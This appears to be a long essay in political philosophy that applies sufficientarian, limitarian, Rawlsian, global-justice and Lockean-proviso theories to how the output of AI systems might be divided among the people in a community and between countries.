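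Temkin's other reply is that every reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist. Equality is one ideal among several, so an egalitarian can regret the fire because it destroyed half of what the community had. Vandamme points out a drawback of this reply: people can no longer use a principle of equality to decide what to do until they have weighed it against everything else. The levelling-down objection is weakest when redistribution is possible. In A, the controller's extra units could go to the 99, so equality doesn't require destroying them.

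### A change at the threshold

Shields keeps a threshold without adopting the negative thesis. His shift thesis is about marginal weight, which is how much one more unit counts, given what a person already has. For an ordinary prioritarian, this weight declines smoothly. As Vandamme explains, Shields holds that its rate of change shifts at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is five units, and a unit counts for 10 when a person has nothing and for 1 less with each unit gained, until it counts for 5 at the threshold. Above the threshold, the weight falls by only 0.01 per unit, so a graph of it has a corner at five units.

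Shields's thesis requires a change at the threshold but leaves open what happens above it. If the weight keeps falling slowly, an extra unit counts for 5 if it goes to one of the 99 in A and for nothing if it goes to the controller, so B is the best distribution. If the weight stays constant at 5, A, B and C are equally good. If it drops to zero, the result is the negative thesis, which Timmer describes as one version of the shift thesis.

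This openness makes Shields agnostic about the surplus, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it. For Shields, A may well be unjust, but the principle of sufficiency does not settle whether it is. Vandamme adds that a person can be agnostic in this sense and still have a private opinion, if they withhold it because they cannot defend it or think the argument is a waste of time.

Casal is wary of treating sufficiency as a bend in a prioritarian curve, a view she says others have called "kinky". She prefers to treat it as a demand to protect people from specific harms such as hunger, homelessness and insecurity. Once a starving stranger has eaten enough, more food cannot help, and any other reasons to benefit the stranger belong to other principles.

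Timmer reduces what a sufficientarian must believe to three claims. The continuum claim is that at least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on a single scale, such as income. The priority claim is that there are reasons to favour benefits in some ranges over benefits in others, and that these reasons do not depend on further effects. The deficiency claim is that lower ranges have more priority. Distributing benefits among people above the threshold requires a separate rule, which Timmer calls a range principle. This rule could be egalitarian, prioritarian or utilitarian, or it could be the negative thesis. On this account even Temkin counts as a sufficientarian, because he gives great need some weight of its own. A controller who cites sufficientarianism to defend A is therefore assuming something that sufficientarians need not accept.

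Even without the negative thesis, most sufficientarians give people below the threshold absolute priority, which Knight argues is excessive. Suppose the only alternative to A is a division in which one person has 4 units and the other 99, including the controller, have about 10.06 each. Absolute priority selects A because everybody there has enough, even though raising one person from 4 to 5 halves what 98 others have and leaves the controller with 505. Adding an egalitarian principle for the surplus does not help, because it would apply only after the choice had been made.

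Knight prefers a weighted view, on which a distribution is more just the more it gives everyone enough, increases total advantage, improves the condition of the worse off and reflects what people are responsible for. Sufficiency and total advantage are the same in A, B and C. Concern for the worse off favours B, and responsibility could favour the controller if the controller's choices had produced the surplus.

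The weighted view still needs a way to choose its weights. Knight tests a version in which a unit below the threshold counts for 101 and a unit above it counts for 1. With the threshold at 100, giving two people 100 each scores 20,200, while giving one 200 and the other 99 scores 20,199. This version therefore agrees with absolute priority in a case where Knight thinks absolute priority is plainly wrong. The same formula would rank A above the division with one person at 4, for any weight above 1 on units below the threshold, because the way units above the threshold are divided does not affect the score. A workable version has to specify a threshold, a weight for reaching it and a separate weighting for the worse off, and Knight admits that this is more than prioritarians have to specify.

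### An upper limit

Ingrid Robeyns introduced the term limitarianism for the view that nobody may have more than a certain amount. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) summarizes two arguments for it. The first is that money from the extremely wealthy could meet urgent needs, while they would give up only things that matter much less. The second is that extreme wealth undermines political equality, because the rich can turn it into influence through campaign spending, lobbying and media access, which reduces the real value of other people's participation.

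If 5 units cover every urgent need, an AI that secured everyone's minimum would remove the need-based argument for limiting wealth within the community. The controller could then object that Robeyns proposed limits for a world in which many people lack the essentials. The political argument would still apply, because it concerns the gap between the controller and the others. How much of the case for limitarianism remains once nobody is poor therefore depends on how much power wealth actually gives people, which is a question of fact.

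Hickey considers whether abundance would end the need for limits. Principles of justice are usually thought to apply when resources are moderately scarce, and cooperation might one day end scarcity. He doubts that scarcity would end, because people compete for status and keep finding new things to want. He also finds it odd that achieving justice should cancel its requirements. In any case, the 99 people in A don't live in abundance, since they have 5 units each and could use more.

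A limit of 300 units would forbid A and allow B and C, while a limit of 100 would allow only B. The limit alone doesn't determine who receives the excess. If it goes to the other 99, they receive all growth after the controller reaches the limit. With a limit of 300, they could have about 7 units each at an output of 1,000 and about 98 each at an output of 10,000. Under A's rule they have 5 each in both cases. The two arguments for a limit also differ over levelling down, because destroying the excess does nothing for people in need but prevents the controller from spending it on politics.

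One objection is that a controller who cannot keep anything above the limit has no financial reason to produce more. In the example, a limit of 300 leaves the 99 better off than in A as long as output stays above 795 units, since 795 would give the controller 300 and everyone else 5. Someone who supports limits in order to meet need should therefore choose the limit or tax that raises the most for those in need, which may mean taking less than everything above the limit. A supporter of the political argument might accept some loss of output to reduce the controller's influence.

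Another objection is that any particular limit is arbitrary, since a controller with 301 units is hardly different from one with 300. Hickey replies that sufficientarians already accept one threshold, so they give up little by accepting another. He also thinks a legal limit can be defensible even if nothing fixes its exact level, just as Timmer argues that a minimum can be. This is a fair answer to sufficientarians, but it gives prioritarians no reason to adopt a limit, because their view already favours moving units from someone with 505 to someone with 5.

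Hickey recommends combining a floor with a ceiling. People are entitled to enough to reach the floor, may hold more up to the ceiling, and may not hold anything above it. On this view, a gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 might not matter, while a gap between $15,000 and $1 million would. Huseby also uses two thresholds, but both describe what people are owed.

Hickey tentatively suggests that a floor implies some ceiling whenever resources are finite. If 10 people have 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can rightfully hold more than 12, which is their own 2 plus the whole surplus of 10. The same calculation for the 100-person community gives a ceiling of 505, which is exactly what the controller has in A, so this ceiling would not change that distribution. Hickey offers 12 only as the highest possible limit and leaves the actual level to further argument about what people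 are owed.

### Additions that a minimal norm could carry

A minimal norm has wide support because people with different views of the surplus can all accept it. It could include Shields's agnosticism and keep that support. Under such a norm, it would be especially important that everyone reach the threshold, but reaching it would not settle who gets the rest. Prioritarians, egalitarians and limitarians could each accept this while holding their own further principle. Frankfurt's followers could too, because it doesn't require them to accept any further principle. The norm should not give the threshold absolute priority, which Knight and many prioritarians reject.

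A tie-breaker would go further. It could favor the division that gives more to those with less when total output is the same and nobody has a prior claim to it. This ranks B above C and C above A. Priority supports this ranking, as does equality where the gap is undeserved. People who hold the negative thesis have no objection based on distributive justice, because they regard all three distributions as equally just. People who think the controller owns the output would probably object. The words "prior claim" allow for their view, but the ranking would then depend on what counts as a prior claim.

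A square-root weighting, a commitment to equality for its own sake or a ceiling of 300 units would each lose more support, because each requires people to accept a principle or a number that many reject. A limit on political influence might be an exception. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration requires equal suffrage, and Hickey points out that one vote is not enough if others have ten. The minimum for votes is therefore an equal share, so a norm that stopped a controller from buying what amounts to extra votes would enforce that minimum.

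## Rawls's duty to assist poorer societies and where it stops

So far the controller and the 99 have belonged to one community, but the controller could be a firm in one country while the 99 live in another. The border would matter greatly to the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on distributive justice. Within a country, he applied the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income, wealth and other all-purpose goods only if they benefit the worst-off group. Between countries, he recognized only a duty to help societies that cannot yet sustain just or decent institutions, and this duty ends once they can.

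Within one country, the difference principle rules out distribution A. If output stays at 1,000 units however people share it, the principle selects B, where everyone has 10. If equal sharing discouraged the controller and output fell to 700, each person would have 7, and the principle would select C, which gives each of the 99 people 8. Between countries, Rawls could accept A, provided the 99 have just or decent institutions and 5 units each are enough to maintain those institutions.

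### The target and the cutoff

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) calls a society well-ordered if it is liberal or "decent". A decent society may lack democracy, but it is peaceful, respects human rights and consults the groups within it. A burdened society is not aggressive, but it lacks the political traditions, skills or, often, resources it needs to become well-ordered. Poverty alone does not make a society burdened, and a country rich in resources can still fail to govern itself well.

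Rawls's duty of assistance aims to enable a burdened society to manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally. Once it can, nobody owes it further help, even though "the now well-ordered society may still be relatively poor". Rawls compared this to saving for future generations, which he thought justice requires only until a society has secured just institutions. He thought money, though often essential, could not by itself correct political injustice. He cited Amartya Sen's studies of four famines, in which the fall in food production would not have caused mass starvation under a government that cared about its people.

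Rawls considered and rejected a global principle for distributing the surplus above the target. He imagines two societies that both satisfy his principles of justice internally, although the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. A transfer could help the poorer group without making either society unjust, but he writes that the Law of Peoples is "indifferent between the two distributions". Human rights documents, by contrast, leave the surplus to some further principle.

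Rawls gave three reasons for reducing inequality within a country and argued that they lose their force between well-ordered countries. The first is to relieve hardship, which the duty of assistance already does. The second is that large gaps lead people to treat the poor as inferiors. But a people with a decent government of its own has no good reason to feel inferior to a richer one, because it can decide for itself how much wealth matters and can save or borrow if it wants more. The third is political fairness, which Rawls thought peoples could preserve by dealing with each other as equals and correcting any international organization with unjustified distributive effects.

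This last reason could justify redistribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) points out that Rawls would have grounds to reduce inequality if it kept some peoples from negotiating treaties as equals.

Rawls's method also favours a cutoff. He asks what principles representatives would choose if they did not know whom they represented. In the domestic version they represent citizens, who want as large a share as possible in case they turn out to be among the worst off, but in the international version they represent peoples, who want only enough to sustain just institutions. Representatives of individuals who might be born in the poorest country would have reason to ask for more, so the cutoff depends largely on Rawls's decision to have them represent peoples.

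### Two pairs of countries that grow apart

Rawls argues against a global principle with no cutoff by describing two liberal or decent countries with equal wealth and populations. One decides to industrialize and save more, while the other prefers to keep its leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as wealthy. A global egalitarian principle without a target would tax the industrial country for as long as the pastoral one had less. Rawls found this unacceptable because both peoples were free and responsible and made their own decisions.

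In his other example, both countries begin with rapid population growth, and both guarantee the basics of equal justice for women. One emphasizes these guarantees more, its women flourish in politics and the economy, and its population gradually stops growing while its wealth rises. In the other, population growth stays high because of religious and social values that its women freely hold. The first country again ends up twice as wealthy, and Rawls still sees no case for a tax. This example extends his point from a decision about saving to the economic effects of a people's whole way of life. He adds in a note that he is assuming nobody coerced the women, and that this needs more discussion than he can give it.

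Suppose that each country in the saving example starts with 100 units and the industrial country reaches 200. Complete equality would require it to transfer 50 units, half of what its saving produced, to the pastoral country, leaving both with 150. The difference principle would let the industrial country keep more if a high tax discouraged saving and left less for the pastoral one. An egalitarian could also count leisure as a benefit and deny that the pastoral people are worse off. The example is therefore strongest against a principle that equalizes money regardless of choice, which few egalitarians defend.

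The people who live with the result may also not be the people who chose it. Many citizens of the pastoral country would have been children, or not yet born, when it decided against industry. In the population example, the additional children reduce the wealth per person through a choice they did not make. Rawls can reply that a people outlasts its members and bears responsibility as a whole. But he counts some undemocratic societies as well-ordered, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that individuals in them could become poor because of policies they had no say in.

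The Mises Review, a libertarian journal of book reviews, asked why the point about hard-working countries does not also apply within a society. If a country that saves may keep its gains, perhaps a family that saves may too. The reviewer was objecting to redistribution at home, but a supporter of the difference principle could use the same parallel to argue for redistribution abroad. To resist both conclusions, Rawls needs a relevant difference between countries and families, and responsibility for one's choices does not provide one.

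### The case for a global principle

Charles Beitz, one of the first philosophers to apply Rawls's principles to the whole world, proposed two principles in 1979. One, which applies even if countries do not trade, would give countries with few natural resources a claim on those with more, so that scarcity did not prevent them from supporting just institutions and meeting basic needs. This target is close to Rawls's own, but Rawls thought the principle unnecessary because he believed a country's fortunes depend mainly on its political culture. He pointed to Japan, which had prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which had struggled despite having many.

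Beitz's other principle applies once countries trade. He argued that trading countries take part in a single scheme of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply globally, to benefit the world's worst-off individuals. Brian Barry objected that voluntary trade does not create this kind of relationship. He remarked that the spice trade did not "unite East and West", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

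Thomas Pogge, who had been Rawls's student, called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. He argued that if Rawls will not let race or class determine people's prospects, Rawls should not let nationality do so either. Yet in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge agreed with Rawls that a just world could include nonliberal societies and that securing human rights is a main demand to make of any society.

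Pogge also proposed a global resources dividend, a charge on the natural resources that countries use or sell, with the proceeds going to the world's poor. He estimated that a 1 percent charge could raise $300 billion a year. Pogge told Rawls that the view in his forthcoming essay had a target and a cutoff. Rawls conceded that an egalitarian principle with a target could be much the same as the duty of assistance, with mostly practical differences over taxes and administration.

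Rawls and Pogge disagree sharply about why rich countries owe poor ones anything. Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, calls it a serious error to discuss the matter in terms of assistance. He argues that rich countries impose rules that keep others poor. For example, whoever controls a territory may sell its resources and borrow in its name, which rewards dictators. On his account, rich countries must stop harming the poor, just as anyone must stop harming others, and this duty lasts as long as the harm does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of Pogge's critics agree that global poverty is unjust but question whether global institutions cause it and whether simple reforms would greatly reduce it.

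Simon Caney argues that inequality can be unfair even between people who share no institutions. He imagines two economies, one rich and one poor, that know about each other but have no contact. Two people, one in each economy, are equally talented, hard-working and needy, yet the one in the rich economy receives far more. Caney thinks this is unfair because the only difference between them is the luck of where they live. He favours equality of opportunity across the world over equality of resources.

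The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to the view that luck alone makes inequality unjust. The island of Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world, and each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is significantly richer than the average person. On this view, the Atlanteans' arrival has made the world unjust, and they must share their diamonds with people they have never met. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. However, a country that leads in AI is less isolated than Atlantis, because it buys equipment from other countries and sells to them.

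### Defences of the cutoff

In a 2005 article, Thomas Nagel based the difference between duties at home and abroad on political authority. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, explains that for Nagel the state both coerces its citizens and acts in their name. Citizens are therefore partly responsible for the arbitrary inequalities that its laws produce, and each may ask why they should accept those inequalities. The state also coerces a foreigner it stops at the border, but it doesn't ask the foreigner to accept its laws. Nagel concludes that the state owes foreigners respect for their basic human rights, along with humanitarian help against dangers such as starvation, but not economic equality.

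Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objects that on Nagel's account a ruler could escape the demands of justice by ruling through force alone and never claiming to act in the subjects' name. Nagel had anticipated the case of colonial rule and argued that the demands of justice applied there, because colonial governments claimed to serve the people they ruled and expected them to uphold the law. Abizadeh answers that however broadly Nagel defines acting in someone's name, this condition must exclude some purely coercive regimes, or it would add nothing to the requirement of coercion.

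Michael Blake gives a more moderate defence, arguing that states matter because they coercively impose the laws of property, contract and tort that structure economic life. Abizadeh replies that states also coerce foreigners on a massive scale by controlling borders, which profoundly affects how they can live and work. Coercion therefore crosses borders, but it may not follow that the requirement of equality does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if an international body forces a harmful economic policy on a weak country, the natural remedy is for that body to stop.

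In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2008), David Miller accepts that extreme global inequality can seem unjust, but he defends a cutoff on the ground that national communities should also bear responsibility for their collective decisions. He concludes that global justice requires protecting everyone's basic human rights, a standard that involves no comparison between countries. Miller recognizes that a nation's responsibility depends on how much control its members have over its politics and on the external constraints it faces. Those constraints could be severe for a country that falls behind in AI.

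### A lead in AI that the other country did not choose

Two hypothetical democracies, Alta and Brava, have equal populations and an income of 100 units per person. An income of 60 per person is enough to sustain just institutions. Brava saves as much as Alta does and provides as much education, but the leading chip makers and AI developers happen to be in Alta, which restricts exports of chips and models. AI then raises Alta's income to 1,000 units per person while Brava's stays at 100.

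The duty of assistance requires nothing from Alta, because Brava is well above 60. But Rawls's two examples no longer support that result, since Brava did not choose a quieter life. His claim about political culture also gives it little support. Rawls conjectured that almost any society could become well-ordered with the resources it has. Even if he was right, it follows only that Brava could reach 60, not that better government would have brought it to 1,000. And if machines did most of the work, a people's industriousness would explain less of their country's wealth.

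If Brava had turned down an offer of chips and data centres to protect its countryside, the case would be much closer to Rawls's pastoral country. Most real cases would fall in between. A country might have neglected research but also been too small, or too short of electricity, to catch up even if it hadn't. On Miller's account, such a country would be only partly responsible for the gap.

AI could also make Brava poorer. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI that replaces workers can affect wages, unemployment and inequality, depending on economic conditions and policy. Korinek and Stiglitz have also warned that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries made by joining the world economy. Many of those countries grew by exporting goods that took a lot of labour to produce, and cheap automation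 elsewhere would reduce demand for that labour.

Suppose this cuts Brava's income from 100 to 50. Brava can no longer sustain just institutions, so it is now a burdened society and the duty of assistance presumably applies again. If money is enough to solve the problem, Alta must transfer 10 units per person, which is 1 percent of its income. Restoring Brava to 100 would take 5 percent, but the duty does not require that. Brava would still have 40 units per person less than before AI, while Alta would have nearly ten times as much as before.

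### Sharing AI across borders

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body on AI proposed a global fund for AI that would give countries a basic level of access. Governments and companies would contribute money or services, and countries without enough computing power, data or training could draw on them. Like Rawls's duty, the fund aims at a floor. But this floor would have to rise as the technology improved, because computing power that is adequate now may be of little use in a few years. Contributions would also be voluntary, so Brava would have no right to demand anything.

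Other proposals for international benefit sharing would transfer access to AI systems or part of the income from them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention publishing research, releasing models, offering free services, providing services through the state and coordinating action globally. Releasing a model has no cutoff, since rich and poor countries alike can keep using it, but a country with more chips and electricity will get more out of it. A payment linked to AI profits would have no cutoff either, unless its designers added one. National wealth funds and basic incomes could spread the gains within Alta while leaving its gap with Brava unchanged.

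The table shows what the main views imply when Alta has 1,000 units per person and Brava still has 100, assuming nobody in Brava lacks basic necessities.

| View or proposal | Where the claim ends | What Alta owes Brava |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls, duty of assistance | When Brava can sustain just or decent institutions | Nothing |
| Beitz, resource principle | When scarce resources no longer prevent just institutions | Nothing |
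| Beitz, global difference principle | No cutoff | Transfers for as long as they help the world's worst-off people |
| Pogge, resources dividend | At a target based on need | Nothing |
| Pogge, duty not to harm | When shared rules stop causing poverty | Nothing, unless those rules make people in Brava poor |
| Caney, equal opportunity | No cutoff based on need | Whatever gives people in Brava equal opportunities |
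| Nagel, humanitarian duty | When people are safe from starvation and similar dangers | Nothing |
| Miller, basic human rights | When everyone's basic rights are secure | Nothing |
| Global fund for AI | At a basic level of access | Help with access, if Brava lacks it and Alta contributes |

Several critics of Rawls therefore agree with him about this case. Pogge's dividend would raise far more for the poor than most governments now give, but it would leave the gap between 100 and 1,000 in place. That gap is clearly objectionable only under Beitz's global difference principle and Caney's equality of opportunity.

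### Shared institutions and national choice

Whether global institutions resemble domestic ones depends on which feature of domestic institutions matters. Abizadeh finds three candidates in Rawls's work: domestic institutions set the terms of social cooperation, profoundly affect people's lives, or coerce people. If Brava's hospitals, schools and offices all ran on AI models in Alta, Alta's rules would profoundly affect life in Brava. Whether they also coerced people there would depend on whether Brava could realistically refuse them. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel make a similar argument about the World Trade Organization, which countries can leave only at the risk of impoverishment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to global economic institutions in one of their arguments for sharing technology.

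Even if no such institutions existed, their absence might not justify the cutoff. Abizadeh distinguishes institutions that must exist before people owe each other justice from those people need to achieve it. If global institutions are of the second kind, their absence is a reason to build them. A defender of the cutoff has to show that they are of the first kind, as Nagel tried to do with his argument about authority.

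The other question, how far a country's own choices determine what it gains from AI, is easier to investigate. If countries with similar policies ended up with very different incomes because only some of them could buy advanced chips, choice would explain little of the gap. If latecomers could catch up by changing their policies, choice would explain more of it. Such evidence should matter a lot to Miller and to anyone persuaded by Rawls's two examples. It would matter less to Nagel, who could accept that Brava was simply unlucky and still deny that Alta owed it more than humanitarian help, because no government acts in the name of both peoples.

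## The Lockean proviso and ownership of what AI produces

Frankfurt, Casal and Rawls judge a distribution mainly by what people end up with, whereas the American philosopher Robert Nozick thought that justice depends on how they got it. As G. A. Cohen explains in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Nozick held that a person justly owns something if they acquired it justly from nature, or received it from someone who already owned it justly. The only exception is for correcting past injustices. On this theory nobody needs a principle for dividing a surplus. If the controller justly owns the AI and everything it uses, the 505 units in distribution A belong to the controller, and a tax that moved the community to B would violate the controller's rights.

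The theory begins with self-ownership, the claim that each person has full moral control over their own body and abilities. Cohen, a socialist, admitted that the idea has great appeal. He found that left-wing readers hesitate to accept a lottery that would take one eye from sighted people and give it to the blind, even though good eyesight is a matter of luck. But fields and power stations are not part of anyone's body, so self-ownership alone does not establish who owns them. Cohen adds in *Nozick on Appropriation* that a sale only transfers an existing title. Everything people own is made from materials that once belonged to nobody, so every title goes back to someone who took something without buying it. A controller who paid the market price for every chip and acre still depends on those first takings.

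### Enough, and as good

John Locke gave the classic defence of first takings in chapter 5 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people own their labour, so anyone who works on something that nature left in common joins their labour to it and makes it their own. He added the condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others". He also thought that people may not take more than they can use before it spoils.

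Cohen thinks the proviso does more to justify property than labour does. In one of Locke's examples, a man drinks from a river. Swallowing is hardly enough labour to justify taking the water, but the man can say that the river is as full as before, so nobody has a reason to complain. Nozick also thought the crucial question is whether a taking makes other people worse off.

Nozick's proviso is weaker than Locke's. It lets someone take the last of a resource, provided that nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open to all. Any benefits or compensation people receive count in judging whether they are worse off. In an example of Cohen's, a person encloses a public beach, picks up the litter every night and charges visitors a dollar a day. If all the visitors prefer the clean beach at that price to the free but dirty one, the enclosure is legitimate under Nozick's proviso.

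Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, applied the proviso to later conduct as well as to the first taking. In his view, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert, or buy up all the water, and then charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to someone whose well is the last one left after the others dry up. But competing with a seller does not make the seller worse off in the relevant way. Nozick also defended a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on their own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. He believed that a free market would not breach the proviso in practice, because life without private property would be so poor that only a catastrophe could leave people worse off than that.

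### Two people and one piece of land

Cohen tested Nozick's proviso by imagining two people, here called Ada and Bo, who live off the same land. He used letters for their harvests, so the numbers here are illustrative. While the land is open to both, each gets 10 bushels of wheat. Ada then takes all the land, organizes the work more efficiently and offers Bo a wage of 10 bushels. Bo accepts because Bo has no other way to eat.

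| What happens to the land | Ada gets | Bo gets |
|---|---|---|
| It stays open to both | 10 | 10 |
| Ada takes it and hires Bo | 100 | 10 |
| Bo takes it first and organizes the work as well as Ada would | 10 | 100 |
| Bo takes it first and organizes the work better | 110 | 150 |
| They own it together, use Ada's methods and share equally | 55 | 55 |

Nozick compares only the first two rows. Bo has 10 bushels in both, so Ada's taking is legitimate. But if Bo could have organized the work just as well, the only difference between them is that Ada acted first, and Bo may have held back out of consideration for Ada. In the fourth row, both would have been richer with Bo as the owner, yet Nozick's proviso still protects Ada's title. Cohen also imagines a case where only Bo knows how to organize the work, and Ada takes the land and tells Bo to do it for the same wage. Ada then gets 100 bushels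 only for owning the land.

The count of bushels also leaves out that Bo now works under Ada's orders. Cohen found it odd that libertarians, who care so much about people running their own lives, tend to ignore this.

The choice of baseline depends on who had a claim to the land at the start. If Ada and Bo owned it jointly, as a couple can own a house, Ada could not take it without Bo's consent, and Bo could hold out for much more than 10 bushels. Nozick has to assume that nobody owned the land and that anyone could take it. Cohen complains that Nozick neither states this assumption nor argues for it.

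Libertarians have since argued for it. In *Jan Narveson's Response to "Mack on Locke on Property"*, the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson (2013) calls the earth "just a bunch of stuff" that people can use, and sees no reason to think it ever belonged to everyone. He praises his fellow libertarian Eric Mack for showing that egalitarian readings of Locke illegitimately shift the baseline. On Mack's reading, property must not leave people worse off than they would be without it, but latecomers need not get as good a portion as the first owners took. On this view, Bo could use the land but never had a right to own it, so 10 bushels replace everything Bo lost.

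Joint ownership also has a drawback, which Cohen acknowledged. If nobody may use anything without everyone's permission, people can do almost nothing on their own, and their self-ownership means little. Cohen replied that a worker without property, who needs an employer's permission to use any land or tools, is in a similar position. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* answers that self-ownership becomes empty under libertarian rules only in Cohen's peculiar case of two people, one of whom owns everything. This answer assumes that many owners compete for workers. It would be much weaker in a community where one controller's AI ran everything and nobody needed to hire the other 99 people.

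Cohen's objection also applies to socialist systems. Once the comparison includes every reasonable alternative, somebody will always be better off under one of them, so no economic system can pass the Lockean test. Cohen concluded that we should abandon the test and suggested the difference principle as a possible replacement. Philosophers who keep the test have to explain why one baseline matters more than the others.

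### What the rival provisos would leave the 99

For the 100-person community, Nozick's baseline is what each person could get from land that nobody owned. If that were 1 unit, the controller in A would leave the others with five times what Nozick's proviso requires.

Mack (2009), in *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, bases a different condition on self-ownership. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, explains that it forbids severely disabling other people's "world-interactive powers", their ability to act on the things around them. A person who owned their body but could not touch or use anything outside it would own very little of value. Mack applies the condition to first takings, later uses and whole systems of property. In a Liberty Matters exchange (2013), he wrote that owners together must not leave any individual worse off in something like economic opportunity,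 which does not set a particular number of units. Rodgers doubts that Mack can judge whether someone's powers are disabled without asking what unowned nature would have let them do, and asking that brings back a baseline like Nozick's. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018) denies that self-ownership can support the condition.

Left-libertarians accept self-ownership but think that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Hillel Steiner (2009) proposes requiring owners to pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a fund, ultimately a global one, from which everyone would receive an equal share. People would keep what they add through their own labour. He describes the payment as redress from people who have taken more than their share, so it does not depend on need.

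Steiner's rule can produce any of the three distributions, depending on how much of the output comes from natural resources. This assumes that the 99 do no work and that the controller may keep the rest. If resources account for 500 of the 1,000 units, everyone receives 5 from the fund and the controller keeps another 500, which gives A. If they account for 800, everyone receives 8 and the controller keeps another 200, which gives C. If they account for all 1,000, everyone receives 10, which gives B. Steiner counts a great deal as natural, including sites in cyberspace and the genetic information that parents pass on.

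Michael Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, defends a stricter proviso, under which people may take resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to get an equally advantageous share, meaning one that lets each person reach the same level of welfare. People with less earning power would therefore get more land and other resources. Otsuka imagines an island where disabled people own the beach and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers trade food for access to the beach, so the disabled people live well and nobody forces the farmers to work for them.

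In the 100-person community, the 99 could own the land and energy the AI needs, and the controller would have to buy these from them. If everyone gets the same welfare from a unit, the target under Otsuka's rule is 10 units each. The controller could end up with more by making choices open to everybody, such as working longer hours. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) objects that Otsuka's supposed compromise gives egalitarians almost everything they want and libertarians almost nothing.

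Fabian Wendt proposes something in between. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, he argues that people need private property because they pursue projects, and most projects require resources they can count on. But people with too little cannot pursue projects either, so anyone who defends property for this reason must care whether everyone has enough. Wendt's sufficiency proviso applies to the practice of private property as a whole. It requires society to design that practice so that everyone has enough to live as a project pursuer, if possible without defeating the purpose of property. A basic income is one way to do this, and Wendt leaves open whether others would work better.

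The sufficiency proviso most closely matches the arrangement in which an AI secures everyone's minimum and the controller keeps the rest. It makes property rights conditional on everyone having the minimum, and ownership then determines who gets the surplus. But Wendt (2022), in *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property*, treats property as a convention. Several conventions could give everyone enough, including one that taxes AI heavily, so meeting the threshold may not show that the controller has a right to the whole surplus. Morozov, in *Why the sufficiency proviso is not enough*, argues that Wendt's case assumes equal concern for every project pursuer, which supports equal shares unless there is a special reason to depart from them. From the libertarian side, *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* argues that Wendt has not established even the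 minimum.

Some libertarians reject provisos altogether. *On Original Appropriation* traces this position to the idea that the world is initially, in Narveson's words, "just stuff, devoid of moral qualities". On this view, taking a thing that nobody has a claim on wrongs nobody. In the Liberty Matters exchange, Narveson argued that two people cannot both fully control the same thing, so someone has to lose out, and that the first to use it commits no aggression against those who come later.

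The table shows the minimum that each of the 99 must have under each view. It assumes that unowned land would yield 1 unit per person, that 5 units are enough for pursuing projects, and that natural resources account for 80 percent of output.

| View | What owners must leave each other person | Output of 1,000 | Output of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proviso | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nozick | As much as they would have if resources had stayed unowned | 1 | 1 |
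| Mack | The ability to use their own powers in the world | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
| Wendt | Enough to pursue projects | 5 | 5 |
| Steiner | An equal share of the value of natural resources | 8 | 80 |
| Otsuka | An equal opportunity for welfare | 10 | 100 |

Only Steiner and Otsuka give the 99 a claim that grows with output. Nozick and Wendt allow the controller to keep all of the growth.

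### What AI takes from the common stock

A company that trains an AI model uses other people's writing, along with electricity, land and computer chips. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) describe much of the training data, including Wikipedia, public software and billions of Reddit comments, as a commons that many people built together. They argue that much of a model's value comes from this commons, but that the profits may go disproportionately to the companies that make the models.

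That may be unfair, but it does not clearly breach Locke's proviso or Nozick's. Copying a web page leaves the original in place, and anyone else can train a model on the same text, so a developer resembles the man drinking from the river or Nozick's researcher with the common chemicals.

The comparison with the river is imperfect, because a river keeps flowing when people drink from it, but Wikipedia depends on people continuing to write it. Huang and Siddarth warn that people who get answers from a model may stop visiting or contributing to the sites that supplied the data, and that models may fill the internet with unreliable text. Later readers and developers would then be left with too little material, and of worse quality. Nobody had studied these effects extensively when Huang and Siddarth wrote, so this breach of the proviso was a possibility rather than a finding.

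A second problem is that much of the text already had owners. If labour creates property, as Locke held, then writers own what they write, and a developer needs their permission whether or not copying leaves anyone worse off. A developer who appeals to labour to defend its claim to a model must therefore explain why the writers' labour gave them a weaker claim. The developer's case is easier to make for works whose authors gave them to the public, or for older knowledge that no living person produced.

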